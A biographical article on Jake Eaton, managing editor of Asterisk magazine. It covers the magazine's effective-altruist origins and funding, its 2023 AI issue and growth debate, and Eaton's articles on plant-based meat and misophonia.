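# Jake Eaton: writer and managing editor of Asterisk Magazine

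## Eaton's career and the founding of Asterisk

Jake Eaton is a writer and editor who was managing editor of Asterisk, a magazine of long articles on science, policy and artificial intelligence. Eaton held the post by March 2023 and was still working with the magazine in May 2025. Asterisk first appeared in November 2022 under its editor in chief, Clara Collier. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good.

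People who follow arguments about AI are most likely to have seen Eaton's name in the staff list of Asterisk's *03*, the 2023 issue on AI, directly below Collier's. That issue ran an interview with Beth Barnes about testing GPT-4 and a debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu over whether AI would bring explosive economic growth. Others will have come across Eaton through Scott Alexander, whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a large following in the rationalist community. This is a loose network of writers and readers, strong in the San Francisco Bay Area, who care about reasoning well under uncertainty and about risks from AI. In the post *Misophonia*, Alexander recommended Eaton's article on misophonia, a condition that makes certain sounds, typically chewing, intolerable. The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and Asterisk has drawn writers from both.

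### How Asterisk began

Collier announced the magazine on 26 May 2022 in *Introducing Asterisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post described a quarterly of ideas "from in and around Effective Altruism", published in print and online. Collier wanted committed members of the movement to find it useful, or at least interesting, but the main audience was people less closely involved, who care about improving the world and don't routinely read the forum.

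The post was also a call for writers. Collier expected most pieces to deal with the movement's usual causes, but said she cared less about covering particular subjects than about showing a way of thinking, which meant taking a new idea seriously, investigating it rigorously and being open about how unsure you are. Examples included a superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) explaining the reasoning behind a prediction, and a researcher writing about a problem in their own work. She ruled out pure philosophy, evangelism for the movement and inside talk about its organisations.

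Collier then listed twelve sample questions, which turned out to be a decent guide to the early magazine. They included how oral rehydration therapy came about, whether lab-grown meat had a niche, how anyone might predict the next pandemic, and what AI would do to the economy over five or ten years. The second issue, on food, had articles on the first three, and the AI issue covered the AI question.

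A commenter on the announcement warned about the pandemic question, pointing out that most biosecurity researchers in the movement would not want a list of overlooked pathogens widely circulated. Collier replied that she had consulted several people in the field and thought it quite plausible that the magazine could discuss natural pandemics without giving bad actors usable ideas. In his pandemic forecast for the second issue, Juan Cambeiro kept to broad families of virus to avoid that risk.

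Readers argued about the name too. One objected that an asterisk beside a sporting record marks it as suspect. Collier had chosen the name because it evoked risk and the stars, and because it suited a somewhat pedantic magazine with a fondness for footnotes. When asked about peer review, she said that Asterisk was a popular magazine, not a scientific journal, and that she would select the pieces herself, consulting colleagues and subject experts where that made sense.

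Asterisk's funding and administration came from within the effective altruism movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, was initially the magazine's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it lent Asterisk its legal status as a charity so that the magazine could receive donations and employ people. The Centre also managed salary and benefits. Collier stated that Asterisk was nonetheless an independent organisation with full editorial oversight.

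The first issue gives some reason to believe her. Collier announced it on 21 November 2022, in *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk* (2022), partly as a distraction for anyone sick of "FTXcourse". The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, had collapsed earlier that month, and forum users were discussing little else. Kelsey Piper's review of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the Centre's co-founder William MacAskill, came first in Collier's list of contents. Piper argued that the book could not quite support its own premises. A magazine that existed to promote the movement would be unlikely to lead with that review. But it is only one article, and effective altruists tend to admire this kind of criticism.

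A forum member who liked the first issue ordered copies for their parents and parents-in-law, the sort of readers Collier had in mind. The member described people like their parents as curious, not very technical or online, and subscribed to several paper newspapers. The member had never known what to offer such people, thinking that a charity evaluator's spreadsheets or a large collection of blogs would not have interested them.

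The masthead of Asterisk's second issue, *02* (2023), lists the sponsor under a new name, Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre. It also credits "a generous grant" from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, without stating the amount, and thanks the staff of Constellation, a Berkeley workspace for people in AI safety. When Asterisk turned to AI in its third issue, its funder was therefore a major donor to the field it was covering, and its neighbours worked in that field. That issue's masthead also discloses the grant and thanks Constellation.

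Asterisk has since separated from its sponsor. According to its *About* page, the magazine's own nonprofit, Obelus, Inc., now publishes it with funding from donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The editors promise to disclose the relationship in any story that mentions a funder. They now describe Asterisk as the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area, without mentioning effective altruism.

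### Eaton before, at and after the magazine

Little is public about Eaton's life before Asterisk. In *The Unbearable Loudness of Chewing*, the article on misophonia, Eaton calls 2011 "my first year out of college", which means Eaton left college in 2010 or 2011, more than a decade before the magazine existed. The article doesn't name the college or any employer.

The best clue to those years is a joke in a job advert. Asterisk was looking for a new managing editor by November 2025, and to reassure applicants with odd backgrounds, its *Careers* page described "the guy who did this before" as a consultant with no editing experience who had apparently always wanted to work in media. The advert doesn't name him, but Eaton is by far the most likely candidate, since he held the post in 2023 and was still working with the magazine about six months before the advert was up. Otherwise, either someone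 else filled the job briefly in 2025, or Asterisk meant a managing editor before Eaton, though there was hardly time for one. Nobody at the magazine has publicly confirmed that the remark refers to Eaton, so we can say only that he was probably a consultant.

If the remark does describe Eaton, it fits badly with an earlier career in science journalism, because a lifelong ambition to be in media suggests that he had not yet worked in it. It doesn't rule out such a career, since a person can write for years without editing anybody. Other people share the name Jake Eaton, so an older article under that byline is weak evidence unless a biographical note connects it to the Asterisk editor.

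Eaton became managing editor within about nine months of May 2022, when Collier advertised the post and called it "our first full-time hire". The other openings, for copy editors, fact-checkers and a web developer, were part-time or temporary. Eaton's name is on the masthead of the second issue, whose cover file dates from 13 February 2023. A note at the foot of Eaton's *Cows vs. Chemists*, an article from that issue which went online in March 2023, also gives the title of managing editor. Given the short window, Eaton was probably the first full-time hire Collier had in mind, though it is unclear whether the appointment came in time for the launch in November 2022.

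Asterisk was a very small operation when Eaton joined. The second issue's masthead lists two editors, Collier and Eaton, along with six copy editors and three fact-checkers. By the third issue, the same two editors worked with four copy editors and two fact-checkers.

Eaton's last known public appearance on the magazine's behalf came two years later, on 15 May 2025, when a forum user named jakeeaton posted forecasts of the deaths that would follow from cuts to USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The user described the post as a cross-post from "a special series we did at Asterisk". The "we" suggests Eaton was on the staff, or very close to it, that spring, though the post gives no job title. Collier had announced issue 9 six weeks earlier, according to the dates on the EA Forum's *Asterisk* page. If Eaton had been managing editor continuously since the second issue, Eaton had by then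 held the job for eight issues.

Eaton left the post after that, most likely between May and November 2025. Asterisk offered candidates to replace him $90,000 to $120,000 a year, the freedom to work from anywhere, and a large say in the magazine's direction. Angela Chen now has the job. There is no known public source for what Eaton did next.

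## What the managing editor did at Asterisk

In 2022, a prospective writer sent Collier a short paragraph and, if they had one, a writing sample. Under the 2026 rules, which postdate Eaton's time at Asterisk, writers submit either a finished draft or a pitch of a few paragraphs that sets out the idea, the likely sources and the length. In its guide for contributors, *So You Want to Write for Asterisk*, the magazine asks for essays rather than news, modeled on blog posts in which someone explains how they worked out the answer to a very specific question. Essays for the print issues average 3,000 to 5,000 words and must fit the issue's theme, while shorter and timelier pieces go on a blog, Dagger. The editors reject any pitch that includes AI-generated text.

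Once the editors accept a piece, much of the remaining work falls to the managing editor. The fullest account of that work is the advert Asterisk published in 2025 for Eaton's successor. It may not match what Eaton did, because it describes what Asterisk wanted from the next person, and Asterisk expected to tailor the post to whoever got it. But it is much better evidence than the job title alone.

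Editing made up at least half of the job. The managing editor would take each writer from pitch to publication, editing the draft both for structure and line by line. Some writers would need close guidance, and others would need debate over small points. Academics who had never written for a general audience might need something closer to translation. Asterisk mentioned removing about a hundred em dashes from a draft, but said that sometimes the editor does almost nothing.

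The managing editor would also find stories, recruit writers, supervise the freelance fact-checkers and copy editors, and get the quarterly out on time. They would write and lay out a weekly newsletter and handle online sales, print distribution, social media, and any events or other ways of reaching readers. When Scott Alexander shared the advert with his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 405*, he mentioned only the parts of the job a contributor would notice, which were finding interesting stories and turning them into polished articles.

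### How much of this was Eaton's job

The only duty Asterisk marked as new was managing four or five monthly columnists on global health, economics, AI and culture. The magazine was just about to take them on, so this was a job for Eaton's successor.

Most of the other duties must have existed in some form while Eaton was there. Asterisk had a mailing list by August 2022 and was about to open a web shop for print copies when the first issue came out. Collier and Eaton were the only two editors on staff, so they probably shared this work, but neither has said who did what. Publicity is the only duty on the list with direct public evidence that Eaton did it, since Eaton posted the magazine's USAID forecasts on the EA Forum.

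The freelancers probably needed a fair amount of supervision. When Asterisk was recruiting them in 2022, it told copy editors to expect from a couple of hours a week to 30 hours in the run-up to an issue, and said experience on a student publication was enough. Fact-checkers could be professionals, general researchers, or people who knew a subject such as AI or biosecurity well.

One example of the checking is from 2024 and concerns an article Asterisk ran by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on a Californian bill to regulate AI. Some critics thought the bill would ban open-source models because it required developers to be able to shut their models down, and developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Alexander reported that Asterisk had talked to the state senator's office, which confirmed that the rule covered only copies still in the developer's possession. He didn't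 say who at the magazine had contacted the office.

Collier's and Eaton's jobs are most clearly separated when it comes to choosing what to publish. In 2022 Collier said she would select the pieces. By 2025 Asterisk wanted a managing editor who would find stories and recruit writers "side-by-side" with her. Eaton may well have brought in some of the articles published between those dates, but no public source credits him with any particular one. So the fact that Asterisk published an article isn't evidence that Eaton commissioned it or agreed with it.

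No contributor seems to have written publicly about having Eaton as an editor. Alexander, who wrote for the magazine, came closest in a remark on Astral Codex Ten about Eaton's own article on misophonia. He said that he had learned from Eaton about research that didn't make it into the article, and that he had suggested a theory for Eaton to consider.

### The AI issue

The third issue, on AI, came out in June 2023 and is the best example of the two editors' work. According to its editorial, they began commissioning in January, so the earliest essays took about five months to reach print. Eaton was there for most of that time. Besides the editors, copy editors and fact-checkers, the masthead lists a designer, two web developers and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which drew all the asterisks.

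The issue included quite different kinds of writing about AI. Scott Alexander reviewed attempts to forecast its progress, and Robert Long asked whether people are smart enough to judge how smart AIs are. Avital Balwit wrote about how to regulate AI, and Sarah Constantin about future progress in computer chips. Kelsey Piper contributed a field guide to AI safety. Carl Robichaud wrote about nuclear non-proliferation, and the issue closed with a short story by Jamie Wahls.

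The editorial, *Why Worry?*, is signed "The Editors", presumably Collier and Eaton, the two editors on the masthead, though it doesn't show which of them wrote what. When they started work, they had expected that they would mainly have to persuade people outside a small circle to take the dangers of AI seriously. By June, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, was calling AI an existential risk, and the editors' mothers were scared. The editors wrote that they were scared too, but that no particular story of certain doom had convinced them, and that they distrusted anyone who claimed to have the future of AI worked out.

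Jonathan Mann's forecast of tech jobs shows what the magazine meant by showing your work. Mann predicted that American employment in computing and mathematical occupations would grow by 5.5% between 2023 and 2025. He started from the 4% growth he would have expected without large language models. He added 3.5% for jobs in new industries built on the models and 1% for projects that become worthwhile once programming is cheaper, then subtracted 3% for programmers the models would displace. Several of these inputs were openly guesses. For the 3.5%, for example, he assumed that the new industries would eventually supply a tenth of tech jobs, because machine learning had, and that 35% of that shift would happen by 2025. A reader who disagreed with any of these numbers could change it and recalculate the forecast.

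In part of his article, Alexander checked predictions about AI that researchers had collected in a 2017 paper. He returned to the subject in 2025 because a team had announced a system that could apparently fold laundry, one of the tasks in the survey. Forecasters had repeatedly and wrongly expected AI to do this before it mastered tasks that look far harder.

### Clancy and Besiroglu on explosive growth

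The longest piece in the issue was *The Great Inflection*, a debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, held in a series of exchanges in the spring of 2023. Clancy, who took the sceptical side, was an economist at Open Philanthropy, which was then funding the magazine. Besiroglu was a research scientist at MIT and associate director of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI.

Clancy and Besiroglu were debating whether economic growth would become explosive if AI could do most or all of the tasks that humans now do, including running companies and designing experiments. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Income per person had grown by about 2% a year, so explosive growth meant 20% or more. Ten years at 20% would raise incomes as much as about 90 years at 2%. Besiroglu put the chance of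 explosive growth at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability at the low end of the explosive range.

Besiroglu's case starts from the fact that ideas don't run out when people use them. If you double the workers and machines in an economy, you can copy every existing factory and double the output. But you also have twice as many people coming up with ideas, and everyone can use every idea, so output more than doubles. In the past, the extra output fed a larger population, which came up with still more ideas. That loop has been stalled for a century because people can only have children so fast. AI workers are computations on chips, and anyone with money can make more of them, which would restart the loop.

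Clancy agreed that such a loop was possible, but thought that the tasks AI couldn't yet do would hold it back. He borrowed a model from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which an invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. In one example, innovation gets harder, so each task takes 1% more hours every year. Machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. The added workers exactly cover the added hours, so growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought this looked a lot like the 20th century, when machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators and growth barely changed.

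In that model, growth can explode only if automation speeds up greatly or eventually covers every task. Besiroglu largely accepted this, so they disagree about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks.

Besiroglu expected it to go quickly. He thought that if AI could do 75% of tasks, a tenfold increase in digital workers might raise output as much as doubling every human input, and he expected an increase at least that large. He also expected investors to target the remaining bottlenecks, since those would be the most valuable things left to automate. And he said the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade, rising roughly 100-million-fold. Those two figures conflict, because twenty doublings come to about a million-fold, and a 100-million-fold rise would take a doubling every four and a half months. Clancy repeated the larger number, and the magazine's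 checkers missed the mismatch. The error doesn't damage the argument much, because either rate is far faster than any human workforce can grow.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow and drug trials take time to run. A robot may learn a trade no faster than an apprentice, because it can't get the data any faster. Many professions require licences, some customers want a human being, and an AI arms race between rival advertisers would use up a lot of intelligence without making anyone richer. He didn't think any one of these would stop explosive growth, but together they might. Besiroglu replied that engineers could test many rockets at once, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that the sums at stake would give people strong reasons to get round regulation. Clancy found much of this speculative. I agree, but his own argument also rested on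 a hunch that most of the obstacles would be hard to overcome.

They were also answering slightly different questions. Besiroglu asked what would happen once AI could do nearly everything. Many of Clancy's bottlenecks are reasons AI might take a long time to become that capable, or reasons people might not use it once it was. Someone could accept most of Clancy's list and still think Besiroglu was right about what would happen once all the bottlenecks were gone.

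By the end, Besiroglu thought anything from 25% to 75% was a reasonable estimate. Clancy proposed that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled. At 2% annual growth that would take about 55 years, and at 20% about six.

So far the economy looks the way Clancy expected. The moderator of *The Productivity Shock*, a Milken Institute panel in May 2026, put first-quarter growth at 2%, which he called good but not great, and he suspected that infrastructure spending accounted for a lot of it. But AI had not yet taken over most of the economy's tasks, so Besiroglu's prediction had not been tested.

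The magazine printed the exchange without declaring a winner. Small print on the issue's masthead says that all the views inside belong to the editorial staff, "especially where they contradict each other". Asterisk was still using the format at the end of 2025. It ran a joint article in which one group of writers who expected AI to change the world quickly and another who expected it to happen slowly described what they agreed about.

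### Readers, and a change of label

People commenting on Collier's announcements warmly welcomed the first issue, which may have come out before Eaton arrived. One thought the website looked better than *The Economist*'s. Another had read the whole issue and enjoyed it, and a third, who had the print copy, praised the colours and infographics. The main complaint was about the DALL-E illustrations, which a couple of readers thought were tacky and would probably age badly. The editors seem to have taken this in good humour, judging by the asterisks in the AI issue.

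A reader who reviewed the issue on the EA Forum in October 2023 gave it 4/10. The reviewer thought the movement should scrutinize the magazine because it had put at least $1 million into it. The reviewer found the articles above average and a few excellent, including one on whether wine is fake, but marked the issue down for its design. The illustrations and large pull-quotes, in the reviewer's opinion, took away more than they added, and without a common style the issue felt like a bunch of forum posts. This was one person's opinion, but the reviewer had gone through the issue article by article, while some of the admirers had only skimmed it.

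Asterisk later developed a much stronger style and began to describe itself differently. Collier had openly tied the magazine to effective altruism when she announced it, but it played down the connection almost at once, presenting its first issue as a magazine about the world and how to make sense of it. The 2025 job advert described it mostly as a magazine that put the subcultures of America's West Coast in conversation with one another and with everybody else. Effective altruism was now one of several scenes a candidate might know, along with rationalism and Abundance, a movement for building more housing and infrastructure.

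Alexander's descriptions of Asterisk changed less over the same period. He called it an effective altruist magazine in 2022, "rationalist / effective altruist" in 2023, and adjacent to both in 2025. Throughout, the magazine has favored essays that start from a puzzle and show their reasoning. Nobody has said what part Eaton played in the change of label. The 2025 advert's first example of what readers might find in Asterisk was an in-depth debate about whether AI will lead to economic growth.

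## Eaton's own articles and the replies to them

Eaton wrote two long articles for Asterisk under his own name, one on plant-based meat for the 2023 food issue and one on misophonia in 2025. The research on both subjects was poor, but people still had strong feelings about them.

Eaton already had some training in the first subject. According to the contributors' page of Asterisk's second issue, he has a PhD in public health sciences and had been a consultant in global health and international development, with clients including the World Health Organization (WHO), USAID and the Gates Foundation. He was therefore almost certainly the former consultant in the magazine's job advert.

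He may have done nutrition research himself. The Brown School's *Limited Conclusions from Studies on Nutritional Benefits of Animal Proteins* (2019), a news item from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a review by Jacob Eaton, then a doctoral student in public health there. He reviewed six studies, covering 3,036 children under five, to see whether eating animal products helps children that age grow. The results were inconsistent, he saw a high risk of bias from industry funding, and he concluded that nobody could yet say whether it does. The *Faculty and Staff* page of the university's E3 Nutrition Lab lists a Jacob Eaton with a doctorate among its alumni. The name, degree and subject all fit, so this is probably the Asterisk editor, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

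### Whether plant-based meat is good for you

In *Cows vs. Chemists*, Eaton argues that nobody knows for certain whether plant-based meat is healthier than animal meat. The question mattered a good deal to the companies selling the substitutes. In a 2019 Gallup poll, 90% of Americans who had cut down on meat gave health as a reason, and Beyond Meat, one of the two best-known makers, advertised its products as healthier than meat. By 2022 shoppers were losing faith in that claim, and grocery sales fell 14% by volume.

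Beyond Meat and the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat, argued that meat is bad for you, so replacing it must be good. Their opponents argued that ultra-processed food is bad for you, and that a Beyond Burger is ultra-processed. The loudest was the Center for Consumer Freedom, a public relations group that bought full-page newspaper ads against plant-based meat. Eaton thought both sides relied on spin as much as evidence.

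Most research on meat and health is observational. Researchers record what people eat, follow them for years, and look for links between diet and health. But people who avoid meat also tend to differ in income, education and how much they care about their health, so it is hard to tell which effects come from diet. The records of what people ate are also unreliable. A typical questionnaire asks people how often they ate each of 140 foods over the past year. In 2013 Edward Archer, who studies obesity, analysed data from a large American government nutrition survey and found that 60% of the reported diets were physiologically implausible.

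With data like that, you can find support for almost anything. Two analyses of that survey looked at whether people who eat a lot of animal protein die sooner, and only one found that they do. Jonathan Schoenfeld and John Ioannidis picked 50 ingredients at random from a cookbook and found articles on cancer risk for 80% of them. Of the 264 studies they identified, 72% reported a statistically significant association, 103 of them with a higher risk.

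Eaton thinks the best evidence of harm links processed meat to colorectal cancer. In 2015 the WHO classified processed meat as carcinogenic, estimating that each 50 grams eaten daily raises the risk of that cancer by about 18%. In 2019 another group of researchers reviewed the same evidence along with four new studies, judged it too weak to draw conclusions from, and advised adults to keep eating as much meat as they already did. Harvard scientists tried to refute this, and it then emerged that the leader of the 2019 group had once taken money from a trade group with ties to the meat industry. Eaton thinks the dispute resolved nothing. That may be too pessimistic, since experts can disagree publicly even when the evidence favors one side.

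### The SWAP-MEAT trial

Eaton put more trust in experiments, and the most widely cited experiment on plant-based meat was SWAP-MEAT, a trial led by Christopher Gardner at Stanford. Its 36 participants ate two servings a day of Beyond Meat products for eight weeks and of matching animal meat for another eight. Half started with the plant-based products and half with the meat. Eaton discusses the results as an argument between an optimist and a sceptic, and gives both good arguments.

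The trial's main measure was TMAO, a compound that forms when gut bacteria consume choline and carnitine. It was much lower on the plant diet. The optimist points to a 2017 review of nearly 20,000 people that linked high TMAO to heart attacks and early death. The sceptic has the clearly stronger argument on this point, replying that only animal foods contain much choline or carnitine, so the result was close to guaranteed, and Gardner himself called it a "foregone conclusion". Some fish raises TMAO far more than red meat does, by a factor of forty in one study, yet almost every nutritionist recommends fish.

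Participants also weighed about two pounds less on the plant diet. But the group that ate plants first gained weight on both diets, and the group that ate meat first lost weight on both. If these trends were steady, both groups would weigh less during the plant phase, because it came first for the group that was gaining and second for the group that was losing. So the average could favour plants even if the diets made no difference to anyone's weight.

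The cholesterol result is harder to dismiss. LDL, the kind of cholesterol associated with heart disease, averaged 109.9 milligrams per decilitre on plants and 120.7 on meat. Eaton's sceptic goes back to where each group started:

| Group | LDL before the trial | First eight weeks | Second eight weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants first | 130 | 112 (plants) | 122 (meat) |
| Meat first | 113 | 117 (meat) | 106 (plants) |

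Before the trial, the participants ate about one serving of meat a day. In the meat phase they ate two, yet the plants-first group still had lower LDL than at the start. The sceptic finds this confusing and wonders whether a bigger trial would get the same result. It is odd, but there are ordinary explanations. People who join a diet study may start eating better in other ways, and a group that happens to start high will tend to drift back down. The trial was designed to compare the two diets, and the sceptic concedes that the difference it found is real: LDL was about ten points lower on plants than on meat, whichever came first.

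The remaining objections are about who paid for the trial and what the researchers left out. Beyond Meat funded it with an unrestricted gift to Stanford. Eaton cites a finding that more than half of industry-sponsored studies get favourable results, compared with 10% of studies without industry involvement. Gardner's team registered waist circumference as an outcome but didn't report it. The trial found no difference in blood pressure or triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood). But Gardner had a record of publishing results showing no effect, and Beyond had no say in the study because its gift was unrestricted.

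Eaton concludes that there is no definitive evidence that plant-based meat leads to better health, or that it doesn't. That's correct if health means heart attacks and deaths, because a 16-week trial is too short to have enough of either to compare. But by the optimist's figures, a 10% cut in LDL lowers the death rate by roughly 10%, and the trial found a cut of about 9%. Someone who trusts LDL as a guide to heart disease could reasonably choose the plant burger over the beef one. They would also have to weigh the drawbacks Eaton lists, including more sodium, less calcium and iron that the body absorbs less easily, though he doubts these matter much to the average consumer in a rich country.

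The case that plant-based meat is worse than meat is weaker still. Its best support is an experiment by Kevin Hall in which people lived in a controlled setting and ate as much as they liked. They ate more calories and gained weight when the food was ultra-processed. But Hall tested whole diets, and the people in SWAP-MEAT didn't get heavier on Beyond products than on meat. Even so, Eaton ends by calling it rational for confused shoppers to fall back on asking what their grandmother would eat. That advice favours beef, and it is surprisingly definite after several thousand words on how little anyone knows.

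A larger and longer trial, with LDL as its main outcome and no money from either industry, would settle a good part of this. Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor at New York University who has written a lot about food companies' influence on research, also wanted independent funding. She took SWAP-MEAT to mean that two servings of Beyond Meat a day were unlikely to do any harm.

The article seems to have prompted one of its targets, the Good Food Institute, to revise a fact sheet. Eaton had criticised the fact sheet for comparing Burger King's plant-based Whopper favourably with the beef one, and for suggesting that yogurt and olive oil were as processed as a plant-based burger. According to a later footnote to the article, the institute cut back the comparison, removed two passages Eaton had quoted, and took the word "health" out of the title, but left the old date on the document.

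### Alexander and the Adventists

Scott Alexander replied when he announced the food issue on Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that there was no ironclad evidence either way on plant-based meat, but he took the pro-vegetarian evidence from the Adventist studies "a little more seriously" than Eaton did.

Eaton mentions Seventh-day Adventists only once, in a passage on why observational studies mislead. Adventists belong to a Protestant church that encourages vegetarianism and discourages smoking and drinking. Many members eat no meat and many others do, so researchers have followed large numbers of them for years to see who gets ill. Eaton cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of heart disease in vegetarians and the general population. Most of the apparent benefit of vegetarianism came from the Adventist data, and the authors considered the effect unproven in everyone else.

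Eaton sees this as a warning. If vegetarians do better mainly when they belong to a church whose members look after themselves, the church rather than the diet may be responsible. Alexander linked to his reasons instead of explaining them, but the obvious reply is that you can compare Adventists with each other. Vegetarian and meat-eating Adventists are both unlikely to smoke, so comparing them removes some of the largest differences between vegetarians and everyone else. It doesn't remove all of them, because members who follow the church's advice on meat may also follow its other advice more carefully.

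The disagreement is partly about which comparison to trust. Alexander's view would be stronger if a benefit appeared both among Adventists with similar habits and among vegetarians with no religious reason to live healthily. That result would still be weak evidence about Beyond Burgers, since a person can be a vegetarian for decades without eating one.

### Misophonia and its small samples

Eaton's second article, *The Unbearable Loudness of Chewing*, starts from his own experience. He has found the sound of other people eating hard to bear since he was about 13, when a click in his father's jaw began to enrage him at dinner. In 2011 he learned from a *New York Times* article that the condition had a name. For the article he spent a few months reading the research and talking to researchers, and found that they had established much less than he'd assumed.

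The name came from Pawel and Margaret Jastreboff, who ran a clinic in Maryland for people with tinnitus (ringing in the ears). Margaret noticed that several hundred of about a thousand patients had a different problem, an intolerance of particular sounds. The couple published the term in an obscure audiology journal. Over the next decade or so, the term appeared in journals only 15 times.

Psychiatrists took up misophonia in 2013, when Arjan Schröder and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam described 42 patients and proposed it as a new psychiatric disorder. They correctly identified some of its features, including the usual age of onset and the typical reaction of irritation, disgust and anger. They also suggested that it be grouped with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and related disorders. Twenty-two of the patients met the criteria for obsessive-compulsive personality disorder,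 a related diagnosis that involves rigid perfectionism.

But the patients had all come to a clinic that specialised in OCD. People with obsessive traits are more likely to go to such a clinic, so the researchers would probably have found many of them even if misophonia had nothing to do with obsession. They had also adapted their severity scale from one for OCD. Seven years later the same group found obsessive-compulsive personality traits in only about 25% of people with misophonia, and a 2023 paper found no correlation between misophonia and the diagnosis. Other researchers made similar mistakes with even less data. One paper linked misophonia to eating disorders and another linked it to three different psychiatric conditions, but each paper was based on only three patients.

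Estimates of how common it is were no better. A 2014 study of American students put it at 20%, and a 2017 study of Chinese students at 6%. They used different questionnaires, and nobody had validated either one.

In 2024 Laura Dixon and colleagues published a survey of 4,005 people, the largest so far. It found that 78.5% were sensitive to typical trigger sounds, but only 4.6% had misophonia at a clinical level. Most people dislike chewing noises and assume that misophonia is the same thing, which helps explain why sufferers have trouble getting others to take them seriously. The 4.6% depends on the researchers' cutoff, and a survey can't show what causes the condition. But it avoids the Amsterdam study's mistake of recruiting every participant from an OCD clinic.

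Steve and Diane Miller, whose daughter has misophonia, were responsible for much of the improvement. They created a research fund in 2019 that has put $12 million into the field, and the number of papers has since tripled. The fund also paid for a panel of 15 experts, who agreed on a definition in 2022 after four rounds of voting. They called misophonia a disorder of decreased tolerance to specific sounds, "or stimuli associated with such sounds", and said that it seems to depend on a sound's pattern or meaning, not its loudness. They couldn't agree that the evidence made it either a medical or a psychiatric disorder.

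### Trapped priors and the lack of a cure

Eaton's best guess at how misophonia works uses Alexander's idea of a "trapped prior". A prior is what you expect before the evidence comes in. Normally, if you expect something to be terrible and it is only annoying, you expect it to be a bit less terrible next time. A prior is trapped when the expectation is so strong that it changes the experience itself. You expect the chewing to be unbearable, so your body reacts with rage. The rage seems to confirm that the chewing was unbearable, so you keep expecting the same thing however often this happens.

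This suggests treating people by letting them hear the sound when they are calm enough to notice that it isn't so bad. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which tries to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going, sometimes does this. The evidence that it works for misophonia is limited. A 2023 review of treatments found one randomised trial, one trial without a control group, and 31 case studies. In the randomised trial, 37% of the people who had CBT improved, compared with none in the control group. In the other trial, about half improved.

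A gap of 37 points is encouraging, but Eaton doesn't report how many patients were in the trial or what the control group received. If the control patients were only waiting for treatment, some of the benefit could have come from a therapist's attention or from expecting to get better. The result is also weak evidence for the trapped prior. Pawel Jastreboff thinks misophonia is a conditioned reflex, like those Pavlov trained into dogs, and he would also expect practice with the sound in a calm setting to help.

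Eaton had meant to try CBT for the article but never got round to it, and went on a week-long silent meditation retreat instead. On the fifth day he was still getting angry whenever the person next to him swallowed, and then angry at himself for being angry. In time he noticed a gap between the sound and his reaction, and found he could choose to ignore it. His experience illustrates the theory well, but it's one person at one retreat, and his misophonia was already mild. He scores 48 out of 250 on a recent questionnaire on which 87 is the threshold for significant misophonia.

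Eaton doesn't expect a cure for misophonia, because depression, anxiety, OCD and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder have treatments of varying usefulness but none that reliably cures them, and he sees no reason for misophonia to be different. He thinks that living with it takes work, and that anyone who promises more may be selling something. The warning is sensible in a field with desperate patients and one randomised trial, but his prediction is less well supported. His basic example of a trapped prior is a phobia, and many people with a simple phobia, of spiders for instance, recover almost completely after gradual exposure. If misophonia works the same way, he may be too pessimistic. Larger trials that follow patients for a year or more would show how many recover and stay well, and several more randomised trials were on the way when he wrote.

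Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, picked the piece. Before reading it, the editor who chose it had never understood why a friend's son used to fly into rages when he heard his sister eating. Duke University's psychiatry department also recommended the article, calling it insightful. Duke isn't a neutral judge, as Eaton had interviewed Zach Rosenthal, the director of its misophonia centre, for two hours and quoted him throughout.

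### Alexander's reply on misophonia

Alexander responded on Astral Codex Ten. He has mild misophonia too, set off by music and background conversation, and he argued that the condition is less about sound than it seems. He had learned of the evidence for this from Eaton.

Some people with misophonia who go deaf report that they still can't stand to see someone chew. Others react to a music video on mute. In one experiment, people who hated chewing sounds hated a video of someone chewing, but didn't mind the same sounds when researchers played them over a video of someone walking through squelching snow. Some sufferers are enraged by a brother's chewing but only mildly annoyed by a stranger's.

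Simple conditioning could explain part of this, because a person who often hears a sound while seeing its source might come to hate the sight as well. But Alexander pointed out that conditioned responses normally fade once the sight and sound stop occurring together, and a deaf person has seen plenty of chewing without hearing it. He thinks the noise becomes associated with other things, such as anger at whoever is making it and fear of being an abnormal person who can't cope. Each new noise brings all of these back, so it really does feel awful, and the brain never learns that noise is only annoying. He had noticed himself straining to hear music through earplugs and a fan to work out whether he should still be angry.

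Alexander had suggested the trapped prior theory to Eaton, so their agreement on it shouldn't count as two independent opinions. His reply doesn't contradict the article, since the experts' definition already allowed for triggers other than sounds. It does add a reason to think that changing what a sound means might work better than getting used to the sound. Eaton had described a technique like this from Jane Gregory, a clinician who treats misophonia. A man who was bothered by the neighbours' children on their trampoline listened to trampoline noises while picturing his cat bouncing happily, and seemed to find relief. A trial comparing this kind of reimagining with plain exposure would be a good test of Alexander's view.

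Alexander admitted that this view so far depends on one striking experiment, some reports from patients and a lot of introspection. He also wrote that misophonia has so far resisted CBT. That is too strong given the trial Eaton cited, though 63% of the treated patients in that trial didn't improve. Alexander had tried gradual desensitisation himself, without success.

Eaton's only other known public writing is the forum post on USAID and, presumably, some of the magazine's editorials. He has not given his own views on AI in any known article, interview or podcast.
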